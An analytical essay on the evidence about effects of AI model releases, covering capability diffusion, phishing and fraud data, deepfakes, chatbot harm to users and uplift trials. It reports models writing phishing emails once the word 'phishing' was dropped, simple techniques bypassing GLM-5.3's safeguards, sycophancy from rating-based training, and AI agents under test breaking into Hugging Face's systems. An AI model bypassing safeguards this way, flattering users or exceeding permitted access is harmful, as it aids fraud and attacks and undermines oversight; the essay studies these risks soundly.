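The launch also alerted people to the dangers of AI. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* says that when the magazine's editors began commissioning an issue on AI risk in January 2023, they expected to have to persuade almost everyone outside a small community to take the subject seriously. Within a few months, attitudes had shifted. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, publicly expressed concern, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called AI an "existential risk".

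This attention counts in ChatGPT's favour only if it came earlier than it otherwise would have. GPT-4 came out in the same few months and would probably have alarmed many of the same people. A participant in the debate about OpenAI quoted someone else's objection, made in a private chat, that if the public becomes alarmed when AI reaches a certain level, an early release brings forward both the alarm and the danger, so nobody gains time to prepare. An early release gains time only if it brings the alarm forward by more than the danger.

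If the warning came 15 weeks early, the full length of ChatGPT's head start, and advanced AI came 1–4 weeks early, as Christiano thought, society gained 11–14 weeks of preparation. With Oliver's estimate of 8–16 weeks, the result ranges from a gain of 7 weeks to a loss of 1, so even someone who accepts the higher estimate could think the launch gave society more time to prepare. But 15 weeks is the most favourable assumption. If GPT-4 caused half of the alarm by itself, the average warning came only 7.5 weeks early, and society lost preparation time under Oliver's estimate.

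The participant who quoted that objection accepted its framing, but also thought it plausible that ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 alarmed people more by coming out in quick succession than the same progress would have if it had been gradual. If so, the speed of the releases had a benefit that the calculation leaves out.

Attention helps only if people do something useful with it. Karnofsky thought that how long officials have been worried might matter more for regulation than for research, so an early start would help regulators more than developers. Altman apparently saw a similar possibility as a risk, since Roose reports that he worried that hype could provoke a regulatory backlash. Oliver feared the opposite, that regulation would be much harder to pass once Google and Microsoft had committed themselves to AI. Another commenter answered that large companies often welcome rules that cost their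 smaller competitors more. All of these effects could be real, and nobody in the exchange tried to say which was larger.

Safety research may also have benefited. Researchers can study how a model deceives or misbehaves only once they have a model capable of it, and Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen on systems that are close to being dangerous. Some people go further and say that most research on controlling AI before large language models was a dead end, so developing those models sooner lost little useful research time. But many researchers could work with GPT-3 through an API before November 2022, so this is a much stronger argument for developing such models than for launching ChatGPT when OpenAI did. The launch may also have brought more money into safety research, but that counts in its favor only if GPT-4 would not have attracted the same money a few months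 later.

Christiano also thought that acceleration does less harm than it seems to, because if people underestimate AI and invest too little in it, spending will jump once they realise their mistake. He would rather have the training of transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a cheaper run leaves more room for a sudden increase. He expected this later jump in spending to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. The argument is reasonable over several years, but it does little to defend launching in November rather than March, since 15 weeks of lower investment would have left little to catch up on.

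## How fast do capabilities spread, and does holding a model back slow them?

A release can also help trailing companies catch up with the leaders. This matters most for dangerous abilities such as hacking, because a criminal who cannot get past one company's safeguards can wait until somebody publishes the weights of a similar model. Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models after roughly four to ten months. It is much harder to tell whether any release shortened that delay or whether holding a model back lengthened it.

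### Routes

Capabilities spread fastest through an open-weight release. Without the weights, a rival has to build its own model, though it can get help in several ways.

A developer trying to catch up can work from published papers and code. The AI-tracking group Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had published only limited information.

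A rival with access to a model can also train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) this way, and about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek R1's reasoning ability to another model. Small models lose much of that ability. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while one distilled model scored 72.6% and a much smaller one scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed to catch up several-fold, but by less than the factor of ten that separates some Chinese companies from the leaders.

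Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps other laboratories do it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and put effort into it. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with much less computing power.

| Route | What opens it | Does a restricted release close it? |
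|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Publication or theft of the weights | Yes, except for theft |
| Replication | Published methods and code | Only if the developer also keeps its methods secret |
| Training on outputs | Access through an app or API | Yes, unless a partner leaks or copies |
| Knowing that it is possible | Any announcement or demonstration | No |
| Independent research, hiring, buying the same training data | Nothing the release does | No |

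Releasing a hosted model to the general public therefore helps capabilities spread mainly by letting others train on its outputs. Anthropic prevented this when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, but it announced the model's abilities publicly on the same day.

### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and later sold access through an API, but did not release the weights. For two years, other organisations that built comparable models mostly did so by extending their own research rather than trying to copy GPT-3. In May 2022, Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B, which it had built as a replica of GPT-3. Building it took Meta only 78 days, including 33 days of training, so technical difficulty explains little of the two-year wait.

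For developers with less money, the hardest thing to get was enough computing power, followed by skilled engineers. Others helped them with both, and none of this help required access to GPT-3. The cloud company CoreWeave gave free computing to the volunteer group EleutherAI, and French research agencies put €3 million towards training the open model BLOOM. The chip maker Nvidia had published code for training large models in September 2019, and EleutherAI, BLOOM and OPT-175B all used it.

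Access did matter for publicity. Excitement about GPT-3 surged after people with API access began posting demonstrations on Twitter, not when the paper came out. A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 pushed other laboratories toward such models about a year early. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind recalled that colleagues there had already started building larger models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". These recollections suggest that GPT-3 sped up work at rival laboratories, but they don't show how much of that effect came from the API and how much from the paper.

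### Measured delays

The most detailed measurements concern software flaws. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports when AI systems first found flaws in real software without human help, and when publicly available and open-weight systems first did the same. It uses two standards of correctness. Most of the flaws a system reports must be real to meet the lower standard, and about nine in ten, the rate for an expert, to meet the higher one.

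An agent called XBOW met the lower standard around June 2025, when the companies receiving its reports judged 72% of them genuine. Public systems met it 5 months later. An open-weight system met it after about 10 months, when Google's Chrome team confirmed flaws found by an agent running on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. For the higher standard, the delays were about 9 months for public systems and 14 months for open-weight ones. Lbath and colleagues also found that public systems met the lower standard within 7 months on all three related tasks they measured, such as writing fixes.

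These dates record when somebody documented a success, which may be long after the model became capable of it:

measured delay = true delay + reporting lag for the open model − reporting lag for the first system

If an open model could find flaws in January but nobody published a success until April, the measured delay is three months too long. Lbath and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper bounds. This holds only if the first system's reporting lag was no longer than the open model's, which is likely for a company such as XBOW that advertises its results, but less likely for a laboratory that uses a model internally for months before announcing it. The figures also depend on a few reports. Excluding the earliest report at either end of the 9-month delay for public systems at the higher standard could change it to anything from 0.2 to 9.7 months.

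Evaluators can run the same benchmarks on every model soon after it comes out, without waiting for a real success. On twelve security benchmarks, Lbath and colleagues found that open models matched the scores of closed ones about 8 months later. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a shorter gap in tests of two open models. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models from most of 2025.

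*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares GLM-5.2's hacking abilities with those of a model four months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of 6–7 months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, while The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimates 5.7 months.

| Measured by | Comparison | Open-weight delay |
|---|---|---|
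| Lbath and colleagues | First documented use, lower standard | About 10 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented use, higher standard | About 14 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months (5.4 to 10.0) |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on its own hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on a combined hacking index | 6–7 months |
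| Lyptus Research | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |

Benchmarks can make the delay look too short if developers train their models specifically to do well on them. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says a subtle form of this is standard practice in the industry. He also thinks the Chinese company Z.ai releases models within days of finishing them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If an American company finishes a model in February and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equivalent in August, the gap is four months by release date but six by completion date. The four-month gap matters for misuse by outsiders, while the six-month gap measures how far behind the Chinese company is.

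All of these gaps measure how long ago the leaders reached a follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. A company deciding whether to hold a model back needs the second number, which is a forecast. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead and others then work out what it did, so the two numbers can differ a lot. AISI warned that its figures did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview.

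Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. That release is weak evidence against Amodei's estimate, because he was talking about hacking in particular. GLM-5.3 provided a better test in August.

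### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, about four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held the weights back for two more weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, so the public could download them nearly five months after the partners got Mythos Preview.

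In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on a benchmark of flaws in web browsers. GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit (a program that uses a flaw to attack a computer) in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives the counts as 50 and 56. A difference of six could easily be luck. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of about 3 percentage points for GLM-5.3 to one of about 6 for Mythos Preview.

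This shows that the two models were close at one important skill, but not that GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking overall. CAISI placed it about four months behind the American frontier, or roughly level with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's gap of 6–7 months puts it level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The leading models had also improved by August. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card reports scores on another exploit benchmark of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had been public since June.

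### Did the restriction slow Z.ai down?

In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at building exploits. Open models usually trail the closed frontier by six or seven months, so we might have expected an open equivalent after 13 or 14 months. On Anthropic's browser test it took less than five. So there is no sign that the restriction made this capability spread unusually slowly, though Z.ai might have caught up even sooner if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

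Z.ai may have benefited from knowing what Mythos Preview could do. It could also have trained on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, a method called distillation, although that model's safeguards would have made answers about hacking harder to collect. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card gives a simpler explanation. The company took the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it further, and hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Lambert also thinks distillation was not the main factor, because collecting answers does not give a company the practice environments and infrastructure that such training needs. This explanation is plausible, but if Z.ai had copied a rival, it would have little reason to say so.

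The quality of a follower's model can't settle whether it was partly copied either. An April 2026 White House memorandum said that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking abilities of the earlier GLM-5.1. If Lebovic is right, a model that performs well could still be partly a copy.

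Access logs would be better evidence. If they showed that accounts linked to Z.ai had collected many hacking answers from Claude before Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, we would know that Z.ai had used this route, but not how much time it saved. To estimate the time saved, researchers could train two copies of GLM-5.2 from its published weights in the same way, except that only one would be trained on the collected answers. GLM-5.3 scored 30 points higher than GLM-5.2 on the exploit benchmark after about two months. If the copy trained on the answers scored 10 points higher than the other, access to Claude would have saved Z.ai about three weeks at that pace.

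A Z.ai training schedule from before April 7 with the same tasks and launch date would instead suggest that neither the announcement of Mythos Preview nor its restriction made much difference. With more cases, researchers could also compare how long rivals take to match restricted capabilities with how long they take to match those sold to everyone. There are too few restricted models for this to be informative yet, and companies restrict the models that are furthest ahead, which should take longer to match anyway.

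### What a few months are worth

A delay postpones harm and also gives defenders time to fix flaws. The second benefit doesn't grow steadily with the length of the delay, because a fix protects no one until someone has found and reported the flaw, the software's maker has written the fix, and users have installed it.

Lbath and colleagues found that in one large disclosure programme, the median time from report to fix has been 96 to 119 days every year since 2016. If a partner had reported a flaw on April 7, the day it got Mythos Preview, the software's maker would typically have released a fix between mid-July and early August, 24 to 47 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. In one study they cite, automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines, and manual ones took 41. So perhaps half of users would have been protected before the weights came out. But in large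 organisations, an update can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

A three-month delay would have ended before the typical fix existed. For flaws like this one, the fifth month of a delay is worth more than the first, because most users install the fix then. But when finders send large batches of reports to outside maintainers, the maintainers fix only 5% to 26% of the reported flaws.

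Attackers can study a published security fix to find the flaw it repairs, then use that flaw against people who have not installed the fix. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who plan to use a delay should therefore allow time for users to install a fix as well as for its maker to publish it.

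### Time for defenders or an advantage for insiders

Anthropic says it restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, and AISI likewise describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, says defenders need this time because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

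Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to this approach. It argued that cyber defence tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams as well as a closed-model company's few partners, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Some evidence supports this view. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. Lbath and colleagues also conclude that AI helps most when the people who own the code run it themselves, since they can fix what they find. A small team without access to Mythos Preview could not run that model on its own code.

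People other than the partners also gained, because when a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. Z.ai's objection is strongest for software that no partner had reason to examine, but even there it supports wider access to a hosted model more than open weights. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that the safeguards on earlier open models did little to hinder its tests. If hosted safeguards hold up this well, a company can offer a model to small teams without giving most criminals the same help.

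Lambert doubts that any one company's choice matters much: "If not GLM-5.3, then another model." He is probably right over a year or two, but an equivalent model might well have taken a few more months to appear. In Z.ai's own tests, the best of the other open models, Kimi K3, built exploits for 70 flaws in the time GLM-5.3 built them for 130. Users would have been installing the fixes during those extra months.

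## Have releases led to more fraud, abuse and harm to users?

Tests like those on GLM-5.3 measure what a model can do. Whether a release harmed anyone also depends on what people did with the model and what they would have done without it. Evidence about misuse therefore comes in four grades:

- *Capability*: a model can do something harmful in a test, such as writing a convincing scam email.
- *Use*: somebody has used a model to do it to a real victim.
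- *Rise*: that kind of harm has become more common.
- *Cause*: a particular release made the harm more common than it would otherwise have been.

People often support a claim with evidence of a lower grade. But a release can also cause harm without a visible rise in crime. Suppose fraud falls by 10% in the year after a release, but would have fallen by 20% without it because of better bank security. A flat or falling crime figure is evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one.

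Criminals have undoubtedly used AI for fraud. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to criminals who used faked voices or video, and people who sent money to someone imitating a relative. They also say that there is little systematic data on how often this happens, partly because victims are embarrassed to report it. Phishing is the best place to look for a rise, because several organisations have counted it for years.

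### A phishing trial

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people to four groups, sent them simulated phishing emails and recorded who clicked the link. The participants had signed up through flyers and mailing lists at universities, in return for a $5 gift card or donation. They had stated their university and field, and expected marketing emails.

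| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| Emails that an AI tool wrote after researching each person online | 54% |
| The same, with a person checking and correcting them | 56% |

The AI tool's emails got 4.5 times as many clicks as the ordinary scam email, but most of that gap is not due to AI, because the experts did just as well with a single text about research jobs. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI tool and the experts is roughly 28 percentage points in either direction. The trial shows that AI can write much better phishing emails than ordinary ones, but not whether it is better or worse than a skilled person.

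The AI tool has a clearer advantage in cost, since it could produce 100 personal emails for about $4. The team took about 34 minutes to research one person and write to them by hand, so 100 emails would take 57 hours. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but usually wrote the same thing when asked for an "email".

Clicks also don't measure losses, because a victim still has to enter a password or send money, and the criminal has to collect it without being caught. University members who had just signed up for a study may have been unusually willing to click on an email about research. On the other hand, some may never have seen the email, since only 60 of the 101 claimed their reward within a week or clicked. The ordinary scam email was not entirely typical, because email filters blocked the first versions and the team made it less suspicious until it got through.

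The same models can help defenders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that the model would rarely raise false alarms, since a filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 18.

### Why the attack counts stayed flat

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for a surge in phishing attacks after November 2022 and did not find one. We might expect a surge if AI lets attackers write good phishing emails with almost no effort. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center saw no notable increase in phishing reports from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed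 to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. The count then stayed fairly stable.

Both findings can be true if writing emails was never what limited phishing. A gang also needs websites, addresses to write to, and bank accounts to receive the money. If writing makes up 5% of its costs, free writing saves it only 5%. The closure of Freenom, a single supplier of free domain names, supports this explanation because it changed the count more visibly than free AI writing did.

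Some criminals may not want more convincing emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that scammers write obviously suspicious messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. This makes sense for scams that need long conversations with each victim, but much less for a fake login page, where each extra victim takes the criminal almost no work. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft counted about 10.7 million attempts at business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier. Most of these were generic messages that took little effort. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, many criminals were evidently not using the personalised method that worked so well in the trial.

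The count can also miss a real change. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) counts a phishing website as one "attack", however many links lead to it. If a gang sends ten times as many emails, or much more persuasive ones, the count doesn't rise as long as they all lead to the same site. Stable figures are therefore good evidence against a boom in phishing sites, but much weaker evidence against a rise in the number of victims.

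Criminals may have been slow to adopt AI, in which case the rise should appear later. The newer figures are inconclusive. APWG (2026) counted 3.76 million phishing attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. It counted 425,808 in June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023. But the total for the second quarter of 2026 was about 5% lower than in the same quarter of 2025, when APWG counted 1,130,393 attacks (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025*). Other organisations report very different trends.

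The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* shows phishing more than doubling in a year, and *New Report* from Fraud.org, a website that collects complaints, shows an 85% rise in phishing and similar impersonation scams. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), however, shows a slight fall.

| Counted by | What it counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APWG | Phishing websites | 2024 to 2025 | +1% |
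| FBI | Complaints about phishing and spoofing | 2024 to 2025 | −1% |
| Fraud.org | Complaints about phishing and spoofing | 2024 to 2025 | +85% |
| Cybercrime Information Center | Phishing attacks in reports from its data feeds | Year to April 2025, to year to April 2026 | +117% |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the organisations collect reports. The Cybercrime Information Center received 87% more reports in the second year, which could mean that there was more phishing or that its feeds covered more of it. APWG misses some phishing emails because email systems sometimes stop people from forwarding them. Depending on which series they used, a reviewer could conclude that phishing had doubled or that it hadn't changed. Together, the series are weak evidence that phishing rose and almost no evidence on whether AI caused a rise.

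### Fraud losses

Victims reported $20.9 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Reported losses from phishing and spoofing rose from $18.7 million in 2023 to $215.8 million in 2025, even though complaints fell from 298,878 to 191,561. The average loss per complaint rose from about $63 to about $1,127.

The 18-fold rise in the average loss is weak evidence that AI made phishing far more convincing, because the mix of people complaining also changed. Complainants aged 60 or over filed 1% of these complaints in 2023 and 25% in 2025. Victims' ages are unlikely to have changed that much in two years, so the FBI was probably receiving or recording different kinds of complaint. Within that age group, the average loss rose 36%, from $1,175 to $1,602, which is substantial but far less than the overall rise.

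In 2025 the FBI began to record whether a complaint involved AI. It counted 22,364 such complaints (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses. Only 803 phishing complaints, or 0.4% of all phishing complaints, involved AI.

The $893 million may understate or overstate losses to fraud that used AI. The FBI points out that many victims do not realise AI was involved. But a victim might also mention AI because the scammer promised profits from an AI trading program, which may not have existed. Even a perfect count would not measure the harm AI caused, since criminals would have stolen some of this money without it. The FBI says that cryptocurrency investment scams, which took $7.2 billion in 2025, are largely run by gangs in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to carry them out. If a gang replaces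 some of those workers with a chatbot, its victims may lose the same amount as before.

We can also compare total losses with the trend before ChatGPT. The FBI's totals were $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022. If losses had kept growing by the same number of dollars each year, they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025, $1.4 billion less than the actual figure. If they had kept growing by the same percentage, they would have reached about $39.6 billion, almost $19 billion more than the actual figure. Three years of data are too few to show which projection is right. Fraud has risen, but the rise began well before ChatGPT, and we can't soundly estimate the chatbot's effect from it.

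Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, attempted a more careful test. They used an interrupted time series to compare about a year of reports before ChatGPT's release with about a year after it, covering 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams. This kind of design is suited to testing a claim about cause, and weekly or monthly reports are much better than a few annual totals.

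But their data do not isolate the effect of ChatGPT's release. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in the same month, which could have changed how many people fell for such scams and how many reported them. Both datasets also depend on people choosing to report to particular websites, so a site that becomes better known will record more abuse. A comparison series that AI could hardly have affected would help with both problems, and Luu and Samuel note that adding one strengthens the method. They reasonably describe their evidence as an association between generative AI and malicious activity.

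A single gang can also change fraud statistics noticeably. APWG reports that the number of business email compromise attacks asking for a wire transfer rose by 88% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and that a group called Scripted Sparrow was responsible for much of the increase. Someone who saw only the total might have attributed the increase to a model released that spring.

### Sexual images made without consent

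Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open image models had added considerable risk of people making intimate images of others without consent. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% (about 350 people) said that someone had made such images of them. The figure excludes victims who never found out. In another survey, 15% of British adults said they had seen pornographic deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people.

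These surveys are strong evidence of use, but a single survey cannot show a rise. The often-quoted estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic cannot show one either, because that share could stay the same while the number of videos doubled or halved. In Bengio and colleagues' review, the best evidence of a rise comes from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The database shows a large increase in monthly incidents involving AI-generated content since 2021. However, it contains only reported incidents, so growing public interest would raise the figure too, and it also covers non-sexual fakes.

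The evidence on sexual images of children is similar. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, on their classmates. In 2023 researchers found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image models. But Bengio and colleagues say the overall prevalence is unclear. Even a good count of images would be hard to interpret. One offender can generate thousands in a day, so the number of images could rise a hundredfold while the number of offenders or identifiable children rose far less. A reviewer should therefore try to count victims and offenders as well as images. Tools that detect AI images do little to prevent this harm, because the images are harmful even when everyone knows they are fake.

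Cause is much easier to establish when one hosted product suddenly changes. Suppose a social network adds a button that edits any photo posted there, and the number of sexualised images of real people on the network rises from 100 to 10,000 a day. The company then blocks sexualised edits of real people, and the number drops to 500. Hardly any other cause would start and stop on those two dates, so the button almost certainly caused most of the increase.

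The estimate could still be wrong for two reasons. If researchers started counting only after a public scandal, they would have no reliable figure for the period before the button. Some users would also have made their images elsewhere. If nudify apps produced 2,000 fewer images a day while the button was available, the net increase was 7,900 a day rather than 9,900. But the button might also have reached many people who would never have looked for a nudify app. A reviewer could check this by asking how many of its users had made such images before. Reviewers cannot run the second half of this test on an open-weight image model, because its developer cannot switch it off.

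### Harm to people who talk to chatbots

Chatbots can also harm their own users without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues report that tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and that some users have become emotionally dependent or delusional. Some have taken their own lives after long exchanges with chatbots, though investigations into these cases continue.

With so many users, some tragedies will follow conversations with a chatbot by coincidence. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. Among 700 million weekly users, that is 70,000 deaths a year even if chatbots have no effect. Raising or lowering the risk by 1% would cause or prevent 700 deaths a year. An effect of that size would matter a great deal but would not stand out in national statistics.

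The content of the conversations is better evidence than the fact that they took place. Records are much more likely to show a chatbot encouraging someone to hurt themselves if it contributed to their death than if it did not. Investigators can use process tracing, starting by checking whether the person's plans changed during the conversation. This can support a conclusion about one death, but it cannot show how many other people a chatbot helped or harmed.

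A developer's choices could plausibly cause such harm. Many developers train chatbots on human ratings (RLHF), and people may give high ratings to answers that flatter or agree with them. This can produce *sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, even when they are wrong or in danger. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which products optimised for engagement fostered dependence, reinforced harmful beliefs or encouraged dangerous actions. This evidence is better than a test of capability because it concerns what actual products do, but it does not measure how much harm followed from any one release.

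An update to a hosted chatbot offers a better test of whether a release harms users than the original launch does. A company could give the new version to a random half of its users for two weeks, then compare how often each half's conversations contain signs of delusion or distress. If the new version did worse, the company could withdraw it and check whether the difference disappeared. Withdrawal can upset people who have grown attached to the version, so the comparison should continue for some time afterwards. User ratings would be a poor measure of harm because users might well rate a sycophantic version higher.

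That test would not tell us whether people were better off with the previous version than with no chatbot.

### Weapons trials

Even the evidence that models could help people develop biological weapons is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. That is a good reason for caution before a release, but it does not establish that the models could provide this help.

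The most direct way to find out is an *uplift trial*. Researchers give one group of novices a model and another group only the internet, set both the same harmless laboratory or planning tasks, and compare how well they do. The difference is the model's uplift. The trial can inform a decision about a future release, but it cannot measure what a past release did.

One reason is that harm also depends on how many people try. As a rough formula:

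extra attacks = attempts a year × rise in the chance of success × years until an equivalent model

Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack, a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a rival would have released an equivalent model six months later. The release then adds 20 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.01 expected attacks, which could still be a serious harm if one attack would kill a million people. A trial can help estimate only the increase in each person's chance of success, and not very well. With 100 people in each group and a task as hard as a real attack, we would expect nobody to succeed in either group. Researchers therefore have to use easier tasks and guess how the results carry over to real attacks.

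The formula also leaves out people who try only because a model makes success seem possible. Volunteers in a trial cannot represent them.

A fair comparison group is also hard to assemble years after a release. Participants with "only the internet" in 2026 can find advice and tools, some of them AI-generated, that did not exist when an older model came out. To estimate what GPT-4 added in March 2023, researchers would have to recreate the internet of that month, including the other models then available. Trials would be much more useful to later reviewers if companies ran them at release and kept the results.

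### What companies report about misuse

AI companies have the best records of how their hosted models are misused. Bengio and colleagues note that companies now frequently report attempts to use their systems in cyberattacks, and that some of the evidence of use by criminals and state-backed groups comes from these reports. The reports are valuable evidence of misuse because a company can see what an account asked for and what the model answered, but they are much less reliable as evidence that misuse has increased.

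The main difficulty is that a company can report only the misuse it catches. Suppose 1,000 criminals use a chatbot in one year and the company catches 10% of them, so it reports 100. The next year only 800 use it, but the company monitors better and catches 25%, so it reports 200. Reported misuse has doubled, although actual misuse has fallen by a fifth. If the company had instead cut its monitoring staff, reported misuse could have fallen even if actual misuse had risen.

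Phishing is especially hard to catch this way. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so a request for a phishing email may look innocent. A company will therefore find clumsy criminals more easily than careful ones. It also usually cannot tell whether an email it helped write cost anyone money.

Companies also choose what to publish. They have a reason to report foiled plots, which make them look vigilant, rather than successful crimes, which could expose them to lawsuits. But a company that wants stricter rules for its rivals, or customers for its security products, has a reason to make the threat sound large.

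Reassuring results call for similar caution. AI companies that investigated propaganda campaigns using their models found little sign that many people had shared the material. Bengio and colleagues cite other evidence consistent with this, such as an estimate that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. But both findings depend on someone recognising the material, and investigators are most likely to miss the most convincing fakes.

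A company could make its reports far more useful by publishing how many accounts it examined, how it chose them and how its methods had changed. If it also checked a random sample of conversations in the same way each month, it could estimate the trend in misuse without the result being affected by changes in how hard it looked. An increase from 30 abusive conversations in a sample of 100,000 to 60 in a later sample of the same size would be evidence that misuse had risen on that service, though some of the criminals might have moved there from a competitor.

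## Did Claude Mythos Preview help defenders more than attackers?

Software security has records of both the good and the harm that people do with AI, while fraud statistics measure only some of the harm. Public databases list known software flaws, and often when the software's makers fixed them and when attackers first used them. This makes Claude Mythos Preview the best-documented case of a release with benefits and harms in the same field. The evidence so far suggests that the model helped defenders more than attackers. It is much less clear how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the money Anthropic gave defenders to use it.

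### From 50 partners to everyone

Anthropic released Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access went to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It argued that the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. For example, the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone crash a machine just by connecting to it.

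On June 2 Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would get access to Mythos Preview, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It wrote that a general release would need very strong safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week or accepted weaker ones than it had described. The difference matters for judging its decision to release the model, but not for measuring the release's effects.

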